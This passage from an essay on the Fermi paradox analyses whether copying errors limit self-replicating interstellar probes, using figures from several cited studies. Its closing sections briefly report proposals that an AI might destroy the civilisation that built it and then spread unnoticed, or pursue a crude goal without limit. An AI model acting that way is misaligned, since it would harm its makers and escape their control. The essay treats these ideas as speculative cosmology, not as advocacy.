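One reader, Randy Chung, replied that a probe could start with crude tools and use them to make better ones, as people did when they went from stone to bronze to steel. Marinko accepts that this is possible, but says nobody has worked out how many steps it would take or what each would require, and that humans did it on a planet with concentrated ores, water and air. Marinko has begun a public design study to find out. Until someone does, it is hard to know how seriously to take the small percentages in the toy model.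 But these doubts give Kowald only partial support. If a probe can't make its own chips or bearings, it fails in the first few generations whether or not errors accumulate, so error catastrophe isn't needed to explain the absence of probes.

### When does replication outpace failure?

Ellery's 2025 paper gives a simpler reason for confidence. Citing Ashworth, Ellery writes that expansion continues as long as the replication rate exceeds the failure rate. This is sound if failures are independent. Suppose each probe builds two daughters, and each daughter independently has a 30% chance of failing. On average, 1.4 daughters succeed, so the population grows by 40% per generation. A line that starts with one working probe has about an 18% chance of dying out, mostly in its early generations, when it has few probes.

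In Kowald's model, every daughter probe inherits the same decline, so all the probes in a generation function equally well and their failures are not independent. Replication comfortably exceeds failure for 44 generations. In the forty-fifth, every probe is below the breakdown level at once, however many there are. Ellery's condition has to hold in every generation, and a high rate of replication at the start does not guarantee that.

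Real daughters would fall between these cases, because some would come out better than others. Kowald's model leaves out this variation, which could keep a line from declining. If the loss of function averages 5% but varies among daughters with a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points, the best of ten daughters is on average as good as its parent, so a line that continued only through the best of each ten would hold steady. With two daughters to choose from, the standard deviation would have to be about 9 points. To multiply as well as hold steady, the probes would need more daughters or more variation than this. The parent might not have to select the best daughters itself, since in the toy model worse probes copy more slowly and stop sooner.

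Marinko thinks machines cannot rely on selection as life does. Life "discards most of its offspring" and has had billions of years to sort the survivors, whereas a probe has to build a specified machine to specified tolerances within decades. In Marinko's view, relaxing those demands enough for selection to work would mean seeding a biosphere and losing control of what it became. The deadline matters to a builder who wants results, but the Fermi–Hart paradox allows far more time, and a line of probes that lost nine of every ten daughters could still arrive. Loss of control is also less likely if error-correcting codes keep the blueprint fixed, because selection would then favour the better-built copies of a single design without producing new designs.

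## Does the objection hold against expanding machine civilisations?

If Kowald is right, the Galaxy could contain many advanced civilisations, each at the centre of a small sphere of probes. A sphere with a radius of 225 light-years has a volume of about 48 million cubic light-years. At the local density of 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, it holds about 190,000 stars, or roughly two millionths of a galaxy of 100 billion. A thousand such spheres would take in about 0.2% of the stars and would probably miss us. For an even chance that one of them includes the Sun, about 360,000 civilisations, scattered at random, would have to launch probes at some point in the Galaxy's history. (Extinct civilisations count, because a dead probe on Ceres would still be a probe on Ceres.)

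The number of stars within range grows with the cube of the range. If the probes got twice as far, each sphere would hold eight times as many stars, so about 45,000 civilisations would be enough.

A small sphere also changes Wiley's estimate of how many probes should be in the solar system now. Wiley multiplied four quantities: the number of settled star systems that have ever existed (100,000 to 10 billion), the share of them that launch probes (at least a tenth), the number of launches by each (one to ten) and the share of the Galaxy that each launch reaches. Wiley saw little justification for setting the last share as low as 1%, but used that as the minimum and arrived at 100 to 100 billion probes. If each launch reaches only two millionths of the Galaxy, the estimate falls to between 0.02 and 190,000. Kowald's spheres therefore explain an empty solar system if civilisations are fairly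 rare, but not if they are as common as Wiley's upper figures allow.

### One exception is enough

Kowald's explanation assumes that nobody builds a probe that lasts. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, revived Hart's demand for an explanation that covers every civilisation. They use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of applying a reason that might suit one culture to every culture in the Galaxy. In Hart's example, the inhabitants of Vega III might have had a good reason not to visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and so might the inhabitants of Procyon IV.

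Kowald's explanation requires that no civilisation ever launches a lasting probe, which becomes less likely the more civilisations there are. Suppose each of 1,000 civilisations has a 1% chance of ever launching one. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. For that chance to reach one half, each civilisation's chance of launching one would have to be no more than about 0.07%. Kowald could assume fewer civilisations, but Wright and colleagues point out that this amounts to accepting Hart's conclusion that intelligent life is rare.

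Kowald answers that finite lives and finite resources constrain every biological species, whatever its culture. Even people with ten times our energy would rather finish a project in half the time. These limits are a better candidate for a universal cause than a preference for contemplation or a tendency towards nuclear war, although species that share them could still make different choices.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) lists groups that might start an expansion on their own once they had the resources. They include utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe, religious groups, dissidents fleeing a dominant power, and enthusiasts such as the British Interplanetary Society, whose journal published Kowald's paper. None of these groups needs data from a distant star within a lifetime. A builder could also make a lasting probe by accident, since even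 a weak check on inherited errors can stop the decline.

### Builders who outlive the journey

Kowald assumes that intelligent aliens live for a few millennia at most. Wiley describes a civilisation that has become computerised, so its members travel in the same ships as its explorers. When a ship arrives, its passengers immediately begin settling the new system and working on the next ships, so exploration and settlement proceed at the same speed.

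A machine civilisation may have a much longer time horizon. A mind stored as data can keep backups, so the loss of one machine need not kill it. In a million years, faultless probes on Kowald's schedule would travel 5,000 light-years, while his declining probes would have stopped about 676,000 years earlier, at 220 light-years. Anyone who expects to survive the whole million years has a strong reason to devote resources to accurate copying.

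Wiley's scenario also changes who decides how accurate the copying should be. In Kowald's argument, one builder sets the accuracy at the start and has little interest in what happens far away. Wiley instead has each settlement build the next ships for its own members, who care a great deal whether those ships work. Those at the edge of the expansion are always planning the next hop, however far they are from the original home.

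Expanding machine civilisations would still have to repair the damage. A settlement inherits worn tools, but it also has an intact blueprint, and it can recover its standard of length from starlight and its standard of flatness by scraping plates against one another. It also has time to do this. If every settlement spent 10,000 years on its industry before sending ships onward, crossing the galaxy in 5-light-year hops at 1% of the speed of light would take about 210 million years, which is still less than Tipler's 300 million. A settlement that couldn't match the original ship could design a simpler one that its tools could make well.

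Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee any of this. Wiley expects a brilliant probe to recognise when one of its offspring is severely abnormal, but a loss of 5% is not severe, and the probe doing the checking runs on hardware built by the same declining line. Ellery suggests that the home civilisation could broadcast new designs to its probes. Radio messages would travel well ahead of the probes, but the probes would still have to build the new designs with their old tools. Broadcasting also requires someone at home to keep transmitting, whereas Wiley counts probes' ability to carry on after their makers die as an advantage. If no settlement can make its own semiconductors or bearings, as Marinko fears, settlers have the same problem as unattended machines.

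### How many copies does it take to cross the Galaxy?

Crossing 100,000 light-years in 5-light-year hops takes 20,000 generations. Ellery gives a far smaller number, 24, and in a 2024 abstract gives 23 as the number of generations over which copying must be accurate. Kowald's probes would fail early in the journey if it took 20,000 generations but would finish it if it took 24.

Ellery's figure counts probes rather than distance. If every probe builds two more in each round and keeps working, the total triples each time, and the sum after 24 rounds is 424 billion, more than one for every star in the galaxy. But Ellery assumes voyages of 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, or 10 light-years per hop, so after 24 hops the farthest probe is only 240 light-years from home. A sphere of that radius contains about 230,000 stars, which leaves almost two million probes per star.

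To cross the Galaxy in 24 generations, the hops would have to average more than 4,000 light-years. Hops that long would avoid Kowald's limit, because the decline in the toy model depends on the number of copies, not distance. At a loss of 5% per generation, 24 generations leave a functional status of 0.29, well above the breakdown level of 0.1, and replication still takes only about 2,200 years. With the full 44 generations, hops of 2,300 light-years would be enough.

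The drawback of long hops is that probes spend more time in flight, where they can't mine fresh material. At 1% of the speed of light, a hop of 4,200 light-years takes 420,000 years, against 500 years for a 5-light-year hop. If each year in space carried a 1 in 100,000 risk of fatal damage, about 99.5% of probes would survive the short hop but only 1.5% would survive the long one. The builder would then have to send more than 60 probes for each one that completed the long hop. At a tenth of the speed of light, about two-thirds would survive the long hop. Sending spare probes can make up for losses from random accidents, but not for wear that affects every probe.

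### Direct launches to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg carry this approach much further. In their scheme, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm powers launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies at 50% to 99% of the speed of light. In the cases they consider with a 30-gram replicator, the launches use at most about six hours of the Sun's output. On arrival, each replicator builds its own swarm and sends probes to the stars of its new galaxy, and two or three generations of probes reach nearly every star there.

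Armstrong and Sandberg do not model copying errors. To allow for failures caused by dust, they send two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, and they assume that a probe can repair minor damage. They hardly need to worry about Kowald's decline between the stars. In the toy model, a line that lost half its function in every generation could still copy itself after three generations.

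However, the scheme involves a lot of copying on the ground. A 30-gram replicator that repeatedly doubled its machinery would need about 45 rounds to reach a billion tonnes, and copying in the toy model stops in the forty-fifth generation. Starting from 500 tonnes, the upper limit that Armstrong and Sandberg take from Freitas's design, it would need only 21 rounds. Because the copies are all in one place, they can share measuring standards, and the earliest and best machines can keep building. This makes the decline easier to prevent than in a string of isolated probes, but preventing it still requires deliberate measures.

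Armstrong and Sandberg consider the possibility that machines can't function over such long periods. They object, much as Hart would, that the same limit would have to apply to any species' technology. They also calculate that civilisations in more than 2.5 million galaxies could have reached us by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, so the limit would have to apply to more species.

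### Expansion that never slows down

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, models the result of such launches across the whole universe, treating each expanding civilisation as a bubble that grows at a constant speed. Its probes gather gas and copy themselves in flight, which keeps the front about equally dense as it spreads. Olson mentions mutation only briefly, saying that it seems to present no fundamental barrier, but notes that the model would need heavy modification if self-reproducing spacecraft proved impossible.

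Keeping the density of probes constant along an expanding front requires many generations. The surface of a sphere grows with the square of its radius, so a front that expands from one light-year to a billion needs 10^18 times as many probes, which takes at least about 60 doublings. Wear can add many more generations. If a probe wears out after a million years in flight, a voyage of a billion years needs about a thousand successive replacements. Olson's civilisations are in a hurry because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries matter out of their reach, but hurry doesn't favour poor copies over such distances.

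*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes loud aliens, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy, from quiet aliens, which don't do all three. The paper argues that humans have appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and that loud aliens can explain this. They fill the universe early, so a species like ours has to appear before then to see an empty sky.

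By these definitions, a civilisation whose probes stop at 225 light-years is quiet. If only some civilisations have this limit, the argument can still hold, with a larger share of quiet civilisations. If they all have it, none fills the universe, so the deadline disappears and human earliness needs another explanation. Kowald's Galaxy of many limited civilisations also conflicts with the paper's conclusion that quiet aliens are rare.

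Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, reduces the problem to three parameters: how often a galaxy produces an expansion (λ), how fast it spreads (u) and the earliest time at which one can start. A galaxy becomes "infected", which means that it permanently stops producing observers like us, either through an expansion that starts inside it or through one that arrives from elsewhere. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, which Kipping's full calculation includes, the infected share f after a time T is

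f = 1 − e^(−X), with X = λT + (π/3)·n·λ·u³·T⁴

where n is the number of galaxies per unit volume. The first term in X covers expansions that start at home, and the second covers arrivals. The second term grows very quickly with time because each front sweeps out an ever larger sphere while new fronts keep starting.

Kipping's earliest start for expansions is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows as much time for evolution as the Earth has had. At a tenth of the speed of light, expansions from one galaxy in a million would have infected half of the universe by now. Near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. A more cautious start at 7.3 billion years, which leaves time for the oldest known rocky planets to form first, raises the requirement at the slower speed to one galaxy in 240,000. Ten times the launch rate would raise the infected share of the universe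 from half to 99.9%.

A range limit breaks the assumption that a front keeps moving forever. If every front stopped at a distance R, the second term would approach (4π/3)·n·λ·R³·T, which grows only in proportion to time and doesn't depend on the speed of the probes. A limit of 225 light-years also breaks an earlier assumption, because the probes wouldn't fill the galaxy they started in. The table shows how much difference this makes. Its first two rows are Kipping's results for the earlier start, and the last row counts stars instead of galaxies.

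| Where the expansion stops | Launches needed to fill half |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, at nearly the speed of light | 1 per billion galaxies |
| Nowhere, at 10% of the speed of light | 1 per million galaxies |
| At the edge of the home galaxy | about 0.7 per galaxy |
| 225 light-years from home | about 360,000 per galaxy |

Kipping regards the tiny permitted launch rate as a fine-tuning problem, and a universal range limit would remove that problem. Kipping leaves "probe mutations" to later, more complex models, arguing that a simple baseline should come first.

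But the same figures make Kowald's design argument implausible on this scale, because it depends on every civilisation choosing not to build a lasting probe. If each galaxy had 1,000 civilisations, a million galaxies would have a billion, and only one would need to build such a probe for its copies to spread through half of the universe.

The distance between galaxies may be a more plausible limit on expansion. At the galaxy density Kipping uses, galaxies are typically about 15 million light-years apart. Crossing that distance at a tenth of the speed of light would take 150 million years, with almost nothing to mine on the way. If no machine could survive the trip, the third row of the table would apply regardless of copy quality. This would protect us from machines from other galaxies, but not from an expansion that began in our own.

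### Slow copying under AI control

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) proposes a kind of expansion that doesn't depend on speed. An AI sends 10-kilogram probes to about 10,000 nearby stars, one a year. Each successful probe produces two or three more from local material, within fixed bounds and subject to audits, and the civilisation can shut down any site. In a few million years there are between a million and a billion sites. Ivliev argues that local repair, scavenged material, spare modules and launches from well-established sites can make up for the lack of perfect self-replication.

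This removes the main reason for poor accuracy in Kowald's argument, since the builder is in no hurry. The audits are meant to prevent runaway copying, but an inspector that compares each new machine with the blueprint would also catch faults. Ivliev gives no error rate, so we don't know how far such a line of machines would get. With hops of 100 light-years, it would need 1,000 generations to cross the Galaxy. To make it across without correction, it could lose only about 0.23% of its function in each generation.

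Ivliev also offers a motive that doesn't depend on results within a lifetime. Copies of a civilisation's knowledge at other stars are insurance against a disaster at home, and they are worth having whenever p·V > c, where p is the probability of such a disaster, V is the value of what would survive and c is the cost of the probes. This is a good reason to leave the home system but a weaker reason to cross the Galaxy, because a few dozen backups within 100 light-years would protect against almost any local disaster. A builder who wanted only insurance might stop at a sphere even smaller than Kowald's.

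AI has also been proposed as a cause of the silence. Ivliev reports Michael Garrett's proposal that AI may destroy civilisations before they are established on several planets, and Sergey Popov's that rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire. Ivliev replies to Popov that AI systems with different goals would not all refuse to expand. Olson remarks that a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" might find no reason to stop at its home world or its galaxy. This is a difficulty for Garrett's proposal, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then spread would leave the silence unexplained.

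A range limit weakens this reply. If the AI's machines broke down after 225 light-years, it could destroy its makers and spread to 190,000 stars without our ever noticing. But Kowald's reason for expecting such a limit hardly applies to this AI, which has no natural lifespan to plan around, could use more distant stars for its goal, and could improve its own machinery. The limit would have to come from something the AI couldn't change, such as a need for materials that no probe can make from local rock.
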